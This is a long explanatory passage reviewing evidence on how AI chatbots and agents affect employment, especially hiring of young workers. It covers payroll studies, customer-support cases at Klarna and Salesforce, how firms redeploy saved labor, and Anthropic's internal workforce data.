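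The shortfall therefore looks real in private office work, where businesses are likely to use AI, but 19% is probably too high for young workers across the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn against applying their figure to the whole country. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

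### Observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the ratings of what AI could do with records of what people use Claude for at work. They count a task only if language models could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. They give automated use full weight and augmentation half weight. They then average the results over the time workers spend on each task and call this measure observed exposure.

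Suppose claims clerks spend 50% of their time on tasks that people automate with Claude, 30% on tasks for which they use it as an assistant, and 20% on tasks with no recorded use. Their observed exposure would be:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65$$

Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of American workers scored zero, including cooks and lifeguards.

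Use through the API also raises an occupation's score. The measure is therefore based on the assumption that automation and API use threaten jobs more than other use does, and it can't be used to test that assumption. If employment fell in occupations with high scores, the cause could be their overall volume of AI use.

One result suggests that usage records add useful information to ratings of what AI could do. For every 10 points of higher observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth by 2034. The ratings alone show no such relationship. But this result concerns projected rather than actual employment, and government forecasters may share Anthropic's view of which jobs AI threatens.

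Massenkoff and McCrory then looked at employment in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with workers who had no observed exposure, and found no significant change in the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point.

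Unemployment figures can miss people who never got a first job, so Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs each month. The monthly rate stayed at about 2% in unexposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones. Over the period since ChatGPT's release, that fall averaged 14% compared with 2022 and was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

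This agrees with the payroll data on who is affected and on the importance of hiring. But both studies rely on Anthropic's labels, so this is not independent evidence about automation. Young people who don't start a job exposed to AI may have stayed in their current job, found another kind of work or returned to school.

### Firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't

If employers' use of AI is causing the decline, firms that use it should have cut hiring of young workers more than firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because ADP's records don't identify the firms. Humlum and Vestergaard could check it in Denmark (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026).

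In late 2024, researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. They asked whether workers used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They then linked the answers to official records of each person's job, hours and earnings, and compared how these changed for adopters and non-adopters after ChatGPT's release.

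Comparing changes over time matters because workers who adopted chatbots already differed from those who didn't. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor had this encouragement, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT was released. After the release, earnings and hours changed in the same way for both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2% after two years.

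The results for young workers are the hardest to explain as a simple effect of automation. Early-career employment had also fallen in Denmark in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, including those that also provided training and a company chatbot, hired and kept as many early-career workers as other workplaces did.

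Although the data end in December 2024, they include the start of the Danish decline, and the American gap had already reached double digits by then. At least in Denmark, something other than a firm's own use of chatbots seems to have caused the early part of the decline.

The study is a limited test of the broader claim. Even at the non-adopting workplaces, which offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work. Some firms may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they already used it, and Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would miss this effect.

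The Danish study is good evidence that giving staff a chatbot did not reduce employment within two years. About 85% of users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks in their job, which helps explain why employers didn't need fewer people. Nobody has published an equally detailed study of firms that use APIs or agents, so the Danish results cover only the chatbot side of the comparison.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with many tasks. The technology magazine Le Monde Informatique reports in *IA générative* that this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

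But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use was not significantly different from employment at other firms. Suppose ten of an insurer's 100 employees normally leave each year and ten people join. If only seven leave and the insurer hires seven, it still has 100 employees and nobody there has lost a job, but there are three fewer openings for graduates.

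Fewer departures can reduce hiring even if AI has no effect. They don't explain why hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but remote work might. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), junior hiring in French office jobs fell by 28%, and the jobs easiest to do remotely also tend to be the easiest to automate.

### Canada's weaker evidence

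A Statistics Canada study released in fall 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette noted that some of the trends began before AI tools were widely available, and that the more recent ones may have other causes, including rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

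The Bank of Canada also found a difference in hiring. Unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while workers in both groups still lost or left jobs at about the same rates. The Bank measured this change from 2019, so part of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

The American, French and Canadian findings can all be true. Hiring may have weakened for young people in general and more sharply in some exposed occupations, with AI causing only part of the additional fall. The size of AI's effect is uncertain, and none of these studies shows that it would have been smaller if employers had deployed AI through chat.

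### Why the heaviest delegators are optimistic

In a survey Anthropic published in June 2026, people who delegated more to AI were less worried about their own jobs. Anthropic linked the survey to the Claude sessions of about 9,700 respondents. For each person, it sampled up to 20 sessions from chat, Cowork and Claude Code and calculated the share that counted as automation.

People who used AI for automation in a larger share of their work with it were more likely to expect AI to improve their working lives over the next year. This held for all six aspects of working life Anthropic asked about, including job security and meaning, and was strongest for pay and the ability to find a new job. They also thought AI could already do more of their work.

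Only 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing theirs. Early-career respondents were the most worried about losing their jobs.

The survey and the payroll data mostly describe different people. About 30% of survey respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations and another 23% in management, both far above those occupations' share of American employment. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. A graduate who can't find a first job could respond if they used Claude, but the results mainly reflect people who already have work.

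In the earlier example, an insurer automates form checking and leaves three of its 20 clerks' positions vacant. The 17 remaining clerks keep their jobs and may spend more time on interesting claims. Those who delegate more to AI may also gain more. A survey of the office would probably find the clerks content with AI, but it would leave out the three people the insurer would otherwise have hired.

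An experienced adjuster may also give an AI agent the work she used to give a trainee. She then handles more claims and becomes more valuable to the insurer, which no longer needs the trainee. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts a similar split in pay between experts and novices when basic AI can work alone. Such a split would also fit the payroll data, in which automation is associated with lower employment mainly among young workers.

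Selection could also explain the results, because people who like AI may both delegate more to it and expect more from it. Anthropic found that the results hardly changed when it accounted for how long each person had used Claude, but length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

The delegators may also be wrong to expect higher pay. In Denmark, earnings grew no faster for workers who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day than for comparable non-users, though those workers were using chatbots in 2024 rather than the agents of 2026.

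## What happened to work in customer support?

Data on whole occupations rarely show which kind of AI employers used. The difference is easier to see in customer support, where some companies give staff software that suggests replies and others let AI answer customers directly. Researchers have carefully measured the effects of suggested replies at one company. Most of the evidence on AI that answers customers directly comes from companies that use or sell it, including Klarna and Salesforce.

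### Suggested replies at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

An AI company built the assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT models about two years before ChatGPT came out. The company trained the model further on past chats, flagging those of the best workers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

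The company introduced the assistant mainly between fall 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget limited the number of licenses, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare workers who had just received the assistant with colleagues who did not have it yet.

| Measure | Before | Change with the assistant |
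|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |

Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, partly because they could handle more chats at once, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have distorted the results. But the gains were similar in a small pilot where the company picked users at random.

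With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth gained nothing, and the quality of their chats fell slightly, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion was easier than writing a better reply. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Some of this improvement came from learning. When the software broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

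The assistant also seems to have made the job more bearable. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager about a quarter less often. Among workers with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25% to about 15%. This drop is less certain than the productivity gain, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on the company's demand for labor. They calculated roughly that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. But better support might encourage customers to ask for help more often, so the effect on jobs depends on how much demand for support rises in response.

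A support center could cut its staff by 12% without dismissing anyone. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual staff turnover in American contact centers at 30–45%. At that rate, an employer that stopped replacing workers who left would shrink by 12% in three to five months. The assistant also made new workers more likely to stay, which may have left fewer openings for applicants.

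The company's own software sent each conversation to the model automatically, much as it would through an API, so these workers didn't have to open a separate chatbot. The workers still decided what to tell the customer, which shows that building a model into company software doesn't necessarily take the worker out of the task.

Newer assistants can save much more time than this one did. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a single prompt. The 64% time saving is the company's own figure and doesn't come from a controlled trial. But if it applied to every case, L'Oréal could handle as many cases with just over a third of the staff time, even with an adviser in charge of each.

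### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, introduced an assistant powered by OpenAI's technology in early 2024. The assistant talks to customers itself. After a month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as before and now resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

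These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 700 people had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have dealt with about 20 an hour and, at 11 minutes per conversation, would have had to hold almost four at once. The 11 minutes may have included waiting time, or Klarna may have assumed that many of the conversations would never have needed a person. Customers may ask a chatbot things that they wouldn't have waited to ask a human. In any case, the number of conversations an AI handles is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces.

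The 700 figure is also an estimate of work, and Klarna did not say it had dismissed 700 people. The company had laid off 700 people in 2022, but told Entrepreneur that those layoffs were unrelated to the assistant.

The financial news site Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year through attrition, and that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted to reduce it to 2,000. According to Fortune (2024), he said the total wage bill was shrinking and promised the remaining employees faster raises. But these figures cover the whole company and are a poor measure of what happened in customer support, because Klarna outsourced much of that work. If the assistant eliminated support jobs, many of them would have been at Klarna's contractors.

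In May 2025, Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which people log in and work remotely. Klarna later moved some marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service, which CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* called a U-turn.

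The reporting supports the claim that Klarna changed its attitude to human service, but not the popular story that it gave up on AI. Its chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries when the new recruitment began, according to Customer Experience Dive. Siemiatkowski objected to the headlines and said that Klarna was giving AI more support work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the company estimated its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

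The recruitment also doesn't necessarily mean more support jobs. Siemiatkowski hoped that the new workers would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna was outsourcing to. If they replaced them one for one, Klarna would employ more people, but the number of people answering its customers would stay the same. The work might also become less secure, since an Uber-type arrangement lets the company add people when demand rises and use fewer when it falls.

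### Salesforce's 4,000 positions

Salesforce sells customer-management software, including an AI agent, Agentforce, which it also uses for its own support. In 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Benioff said AI had handled about 1.5 million conversations and people roughly the same number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

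Salesforce had 44% fewer people in support, and AI was handling half the conversations. These figures are fairly consistent, but they suggest replacement only if the total number of conversations stayed about the same and the AI's half was no easier than the rest.

By February 2026, Salesforce was giving a different account. A spokesperson said the company "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI" and had not laid off 4,000 employees (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). It had restructured support over several months by moving people to other work, mainly in sales, and leaving some vacancies unfilled.

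Both accounts are consistent with a support department that is 4,000 positions smaller, but they disagree about the cause. Salesforce has a commercial reason to give either one, since Benioff's helps sell Agentforce to companies that want to cut costs and the spokesperson's is less likely to alarm employees and customers. Public layoff records can't establish which account is right. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, notes that the company cut 93 jobs in Washington state in September 2025, far fewer than 4,000, but the 9,000 support workers were spread around the world and many may have transferred or left on their own. The 133 cuts announced in August 2026 are even weaker evidence about support, because they fell mostly on engineers and the filings didn't mention AI.

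Salesforce also changed how its agents work. telecomlive's *After laying off 4,000 employees and automating with AI agents* summarizes a report by The Information in which Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, said that "all of us were more confident about large language models a year ago". A home security company had told Agentforce to send a satisfaction survey after every customer interaction, but critics of the product said the AI sometimes failed to send it. Salesforce and the company replaced that step with a fixed rule that sends the survey automatically.

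When a company finds a language model unreliable, it can often use ordinary software instead, so relying less on AI doesn't have to mean more jobs. The survey, for example, didn't go back to a human worker, although some commentators treated such changes as evidence that Salesforce had been wrong to cut staff. Salesforce hasn't given up on autonomous service. In June 2026, it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose AI agent resolves customers' questions from start to finish by chat, email and phone (Salesforce, 2026).

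### From suggesting replies to sending them

The 12% saving at the software company and the 44% cut at Salesforce do not show that autonomous AI eliminates more jobs than assistance, because the figures measure different things. The 12% is a calculation of hours the company could save, and the 44% is a chief executive's account of positions that have gone. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had a good comparison group but no staffing data. Klarna and Salesforce have talked about their staffing, but without any comparison group.

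The companies also differed in their work and technology. A 40-minute chat about payroll taxes is harder to automate than a question about a late refund. The software company probably couldn't have chosen autonomous AI in 2020, because workers rejected most of the assistant's suggestions and it offered none in 30–40% of chats. L'Oréal's 64% suggests that a good assistant can save about as much human time as an autonomous system that handles two-thirds of conversations.

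A company that uses a model to assist workers may later replace them. Each time a worker sends a suggestion unchanged, the company learns more about which replies might be safe to send without review, and this can help it build an autonomous system. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond write that firms may respond to novices becoming more productive by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces their labor altogether. A study that ends a few months after an assistant is introduced would record the productivity gains but miss any later job losses.

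The best workers have the most reason to worry about being replaced, because the assistant was trained on their chats but barely raised their productivity. The company still needs them to solve new problems. The researchers found that top workers followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, and warn that future models could have fewer original solutions to learn from. They ask whether companies should pay workers for their training data.

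Some companies use both kinds of AI at once. Smarsh, a communications software company, has one agent that answers customers and another that helps its support staff. It reports that the first resolves 72% of its requests without a person, and that the second saves staff more than seven hours per case (Smarsh, 2026). Neither figure measures jobs, and both come from a press release promoting the products. But a company like this would be a good place to study the change from assistance to autonomy, if researchers also counted its contractors' workers. Otherwise they would miss the jobs lost when a company ended an outsourcing contract.

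### Call center employment around the world

In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data company's quarterly figures, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent quarters. The latest of these year-over-year declines was the steepest.

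A 5.3% fall is small compared with what Klarna and Salesforce describe. Either few companies have gone as far as they have, or growth elsewhere has made up for most of the cuts. The decline may also continue. Revelio Labs notes that the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to rise and fall with other white-collar employment. After ChatGPT's release, call center employment stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general economic slowdown therefore can't explain the difference, but other changes specific to customer support could, such as better self-service websites or the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping.

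The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to government figures cited by Contact Center Pipeline. The consulting firm WDGC believes the true fall is closer to 10%, but it still expects employers to fill more than 750,000 positions a year because so many people leave.

*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers in Philippine contact centers and business process management, up 4%. The country's wider outsourcing industry, which includes IT services, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), but the article describes entry-level opportunities as a challenge. That concern also fits the American payroll data on young workers in occupations exposed to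 AI.

One explanation for the contrast is that AI helps companies move support work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. *Generative AI at Work* offers some support for this explanation, because the assistant improved the English of workers in the Philippines more than that of workers in the United States. An assistant could then protect a job in Manila while making it easier for an employer to close an office in Nevada, so a study of either office alone would be misleading about its effect on employment.

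But offshoring doesn't fully explain why the figures differ, since Revelio Labs found that call centers had stalled or shrunk in middle-income countries as a group. The Philippines may be an exception, or the association may be counting growth in back-office work that Revelio Labs leaves out. The association also has an interest in presenting AI as good for its members. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in Fortune, argues that falling unemployment in the Philippines and India is evidence against large-scale displacement. But his comparison starts in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping unemployment high, so the recovery from the pandemic could have hidden a considerable loss of call center jobs.

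Where support workers go after leaving their jobs depends partly on who employed them. Salesforce says it moved many of its support staff into sales. An outsourcing company may have no similar jobs to offer its workers when a client needs fewer of them. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of call center workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data. Typical pay in those jobs was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

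## What do firms do with the labor that AI saves?

The companies that automated customer support still had to decide what to do with the people whose work the AI took over. Any employer that saves labor with AI faces the same decision. The insurer whose form-checking pipeline frees 120 of its 20 clerks' 800 weekly hours, for example, has at least five ways to use them:

| Choice | Clerks | Hours per clerk | Claims handled |
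|---|---|---|---|
| More output | 20 | 40 | 18% more |
| Fewer hires | 17, once three have left | 40 | unchanged |
| Layoffs | 17, immediately | 40 | unchanged |
| Broader roles | 20 | 40 | unchanged, plus 120 hours of other work |
| Shorter hours | 20 | 34 | unchanged |

Apart from the extra claims in the first office, the AI company's usage records would look the same in all five.

An insurer can use the saved labor to process more claims only if customers file more. An insurer that is already growing can process more claims and also hire fewer new clerks than it would have without AI. For example, an office with 20 clerks that expected 18% more claims would have needed three or four more clerks, but now it can manage with the 20 it has.

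### Growing without hiring

Many of Anthropic's customers describe doing this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including AI startups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. The researchers wanted a varied sample, not a representative one (Faisal, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, 2026).

The main counts come from two press reports, Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) and *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

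| What the company did because of AI | Companies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired less | about two-thirds |
| Hired more | 10 |
| Cut back on outside contractors | 9 |
| Dismissed employees who firmly resisted AI | 5 |
| Eliminated positions and dismissed the people in them | 2 |

Among the interviewees' uses of AI that had a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, 虎嗅网 reports. Only 7% benefited employees directly, mostly by removing tedious work, and 1% gave them more time off.

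Most of the companies were growing, so they could hire less while using AI mainly to increase output. According to Neely, most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. The ten companies that hired more did so mainly to introduce the AI tools.

When a company grows without hiring, its headcount may never fall, so that figure doesn't show the effect on workers. The people affected are those who would have applied for jobs the company never advertised. Cuts to contractors are also easy to miss, as at Klarna. One financial company in the study cut more than 100 offshore data and software contractors.

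These counts don't give rates for the whole economy. Two of the 58 companies, or about 3%, replaced workers with AI, but the share of all American employers may differ because the sample includes only Anthropic's customers. A company that hired one person fewer also counts the same as one that hired a thousand fewer. Interviewees had to guess how many people their companies would have hired without AI. Six startups estimated that they would need four times as many staff on average, but nobody can check those estimates.

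Anthropic sells the product that these companies use, so it has an interest in reporting more output and few layoffs. The finding that two-thirds of its customers hired less is somewhat more credible because it is not obviously good publicity. The interviews were also anonymous, so managers had less reason to exaggerate in order to impress investors.

### One agent, several outcomes

One company in the study introduced an agent that checks documents against the company's approval rules. According to 虎嗅网, managers wanted to double each reviewer's output and cut planned hiring of reviewers for the next year by more than 90%.

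A modest saving in labor can cut a company's hiring by 90% without shrinking its workforce. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers and expects 20% more documents, so it plans to hire 20 people. If an AI agent makes each reviewer 18% more productive, about 102 reviewers can do all the work. The company then hires two people instead of 20 and still employs more reviewers than before.

What happens to the time the agent saves reviewers is still unsettled. Some now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers have found it hard to persuade reviewers to accept twice the workload and have considered offering gift cards as an incentive. The company can avoid hiring if reviewers speed up, but otherwise they may have easier days and the company may have to hire.

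Project managers at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning, collect progress updates and write a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important problems. Salesforce's support department, by contrast, became much smaller around the time the company introduced a support agent.

An agent could also lead to layoffs, but employers' explanations for layoffs are often disputed. Barclays plans to cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its staff, and its executives cite productivity gains from AI. The trade union Unite says the bank is using AI as an excuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Futurism reports that former employees of the payments company Block made a similar complaint, blaming its layoffs on excessive hiring during the pandemic.

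Employers can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, but they can also reduce hiring without anyone noticing. As Neely points out, a hiring freeze needs no announcement or consultation. Counting announced AI layoffs could therefore overstate how many layoffs AI causes while missing a larger reduction in hiring.

### Who controls the saved time?

*Working with AI* contrasts two ways of introducing AI. In top-down automation, managers choose a process and organize the work so that AI can do it. In bottom-up experimentation, employees try AI on their own tasks and keep what helps.

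Top-down projects often depend on the people whose work they threaten, because experts have to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. One employee compared helping with such a project to building their own coffin. Faisal reports that these projects could also make people fear for their jobs or worry about surveillance. Some companies do use AI to monitor workers. One supervisor starts the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and errors, and can ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour.

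When employees experiment with AI on their own initiative, they are the first to know how much time it has saved, and may be the only ones. In a study of about 100 pieces of software that people had built with AI, around 80% automated tasks previously done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and the rest replaced existing software. For example, a quality inspector at a chemical plant who could not code built a program to monitor filtration rates.

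Some employees keep the time AI saves for themselves. An executive told the interviewers that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some employees at the companies he invested in were working only half days. These are managers' suspicions, not measurements of working hours, but they suggest that shorter hours are more common than the 1% figure implies, since people who hide their free time are unlikely to tell an interviewer that it is a benefit.

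It makes sense for workers to hide an AI shortcut if sharing it would lead to more work or a lost job. A legal assistant called Mark was afraid he would be fired when two partners asked to discuss his use of AI, but they wanted to know how he wrote such good letters with it. He still preferred to keep his method secret because it gave him an advantage over his colleagues.

AI can also save one person time while creating work for someone else. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for long AI-generated messages that take seconds to send and much longer to understand. One IT team received seven pages of instructions that a colleague had produced with Claude. Software that employees build themselves also needs maintenance. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard, but dropped the idea because ready-made software cost only $30–100 a month and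 the firm wouldn't have to maintain it.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a report from an MIT working group, studied early uses of AI at more than 20 large companies in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. It found that bottom-up uses gave workers freedom, but the benefits varied so widely that companies had trouble measuring them. Hours saved were an incomplete measure of success because companies could also gain by improving quality or doing things they couldn't do before.

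If 20 employees each save two hours a week, together they save one person's working week. But none of the 20 jobs becomes unnecessary until somebody redistributes the work, which may be one reason layoffs have been rare so far.

### Reorganizing the work

Anthropic found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved redistributing work. Some companies combined the work of product managers, designers, developers and testers so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others combined finding, selling to and looking after customers into one job.

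Broader roles don't necessarily protect employment. If four specialists each become able to build a whole product, the company can develop four products at once or one product with one person. The study can't show that reorganizing made AI more valuable, because the interviewees judged the value of each use themselves and companies may reorganize only around tools that already work well.

Firms that reorganize also have to deal with whatever limits output next. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had no staff who could support customers in all of them. In software companies, faster coding leaves people with more code to review and more decisions about what to build. Moving employees to these tasks can raise output only if they have the skills to do them.

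The companies that Armstrong and Shah studied used AI on three kinds of problem. In the first, simple tasks piled up and kept people from more valuable work. In the second, called the "cafeteria problem", someone had to consult experts in several fields and combine their advice. Companies used AI to predict what those experts would say. In the third, novices needed extra time to do complex work.

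An insurer could use AI to check claim forms for its clerks, draft advice they would otherwise request from lawyers and engineers, and help new clerks with unusual policies. Checking forms frees the clerks' time for work they already have waiting. Drafting advice might reduce demand for the lawyers and engineers, and helping new clerks might let the insurer hire people with less experience.

The most mature projects each addressed a problem that the company had been trying to solve before generative AI, combined AI with other technologies, and often relied on support and advice from people who knew the work. Because the company needs their help, these experts have some influence over how it uses AI, at least until the system works without them.

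Armstrong and Shah also found that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service representatives, for example, now monitor customers' exchanges with a bot. The quality of these jobs varies widely. Checking AI-generated text all day can be tedious, while diagnosing why a complex system has failed takes skill. Some of the tools reduced the expertise workers needed, while others required as much as before or more.

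The researchers conclude that employers decide whether AI leads to better jobs. The differences between companies support this, but the study covers early experiments, run before anyone knew which arrangement was cheapest. Managers may have less choice once competitors find out which one is. The study was mainly about the quality of jobs, so it provides little evidence about the number of jobs. Google, which sells AI, was one of its two funders.

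Firms also choose whether to keep training junior staff. One company in Anthropic's interviews decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. A law firm faced the same choice when AI began drafting some of its documents, but it kept its junior lawyers and had them review the drafts with senior colleagues so that they would still learn to recognize a good one. The first company saves more now but may later have trouble finding experienced analysts.

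### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic is one example of a company that uses agents for much of its work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined employment and usage records with staff surveys and interviews. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour worked by a person, not counting agents that ran entirely on their own.

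The company mostly used the extra capacity to do more work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that engineers' code contributions grew fivefold in six months. Salespeople closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, though people may adopt a tool at times when they have more work to do.

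Anthropic acknowledges that more code is not necessarily more useful code but has seen no sign that quality has declined, according to *Anthropic报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An earlier survey by Anthropic (2025) of 132 of its engineers and researchers also found that AI increased output more than it reduced working time. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done. The survey couldn't establish what people did with the time they saved.

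Agents have made human attention the bottleneck at Anthropic. An employee can start several agents at once, but each one eventually stops with a question or a result, and a person can deal with only one at a time. Waiting for human input took 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. In a 100-minute session with that much waiting, an agent that worked twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a person who responded twice as fast would save 40.

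Even nontechnical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

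Some of this attention may be wasted. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If much of the agents' output has little value, the company could relieve the bottleneck by starting fewer agents.

While attention is scarce, a company has good reason to hire people who can judge an agent's work without much help. Anthropic's hiring managers now value autonomy and judgment more and technical expertise less. Since early 2025, junior employees have fallen from 21% to 14% of staff in technical departments and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. This resembles the theoretical prediction that automation leads firms to hire juniors who are more knowledgeable, although Anthropic seems to be hiring fewer juniors and more senior staff instead.

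These are shares of a company that tripled in size within a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese press account. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. If total headcount tripled over the same period, the number of junior technical employees rose by about 80%, even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. This is a rough estimate because the dates don't match exactly. A company that triples its technical hiring can also cut the junior share of those hires from 27% to 9% and still hire as many juniors as before.

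There is better evidence that AI reduced hiring within particular teams. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior employment also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work, and advertisements for junior positions fell sharply after December 2025. But AI may not be the only reason for the shift away from junior hiring, because a well-known, fast-growing company may also attract experienced people who would once have turned it down.

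Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian doubted the motives behind the study and its framing. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said it was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditors had assessed it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. The claim that agents outwork employees six to one advertises the company's product as well as describing its workplace, so the records behind it should be checked independently.

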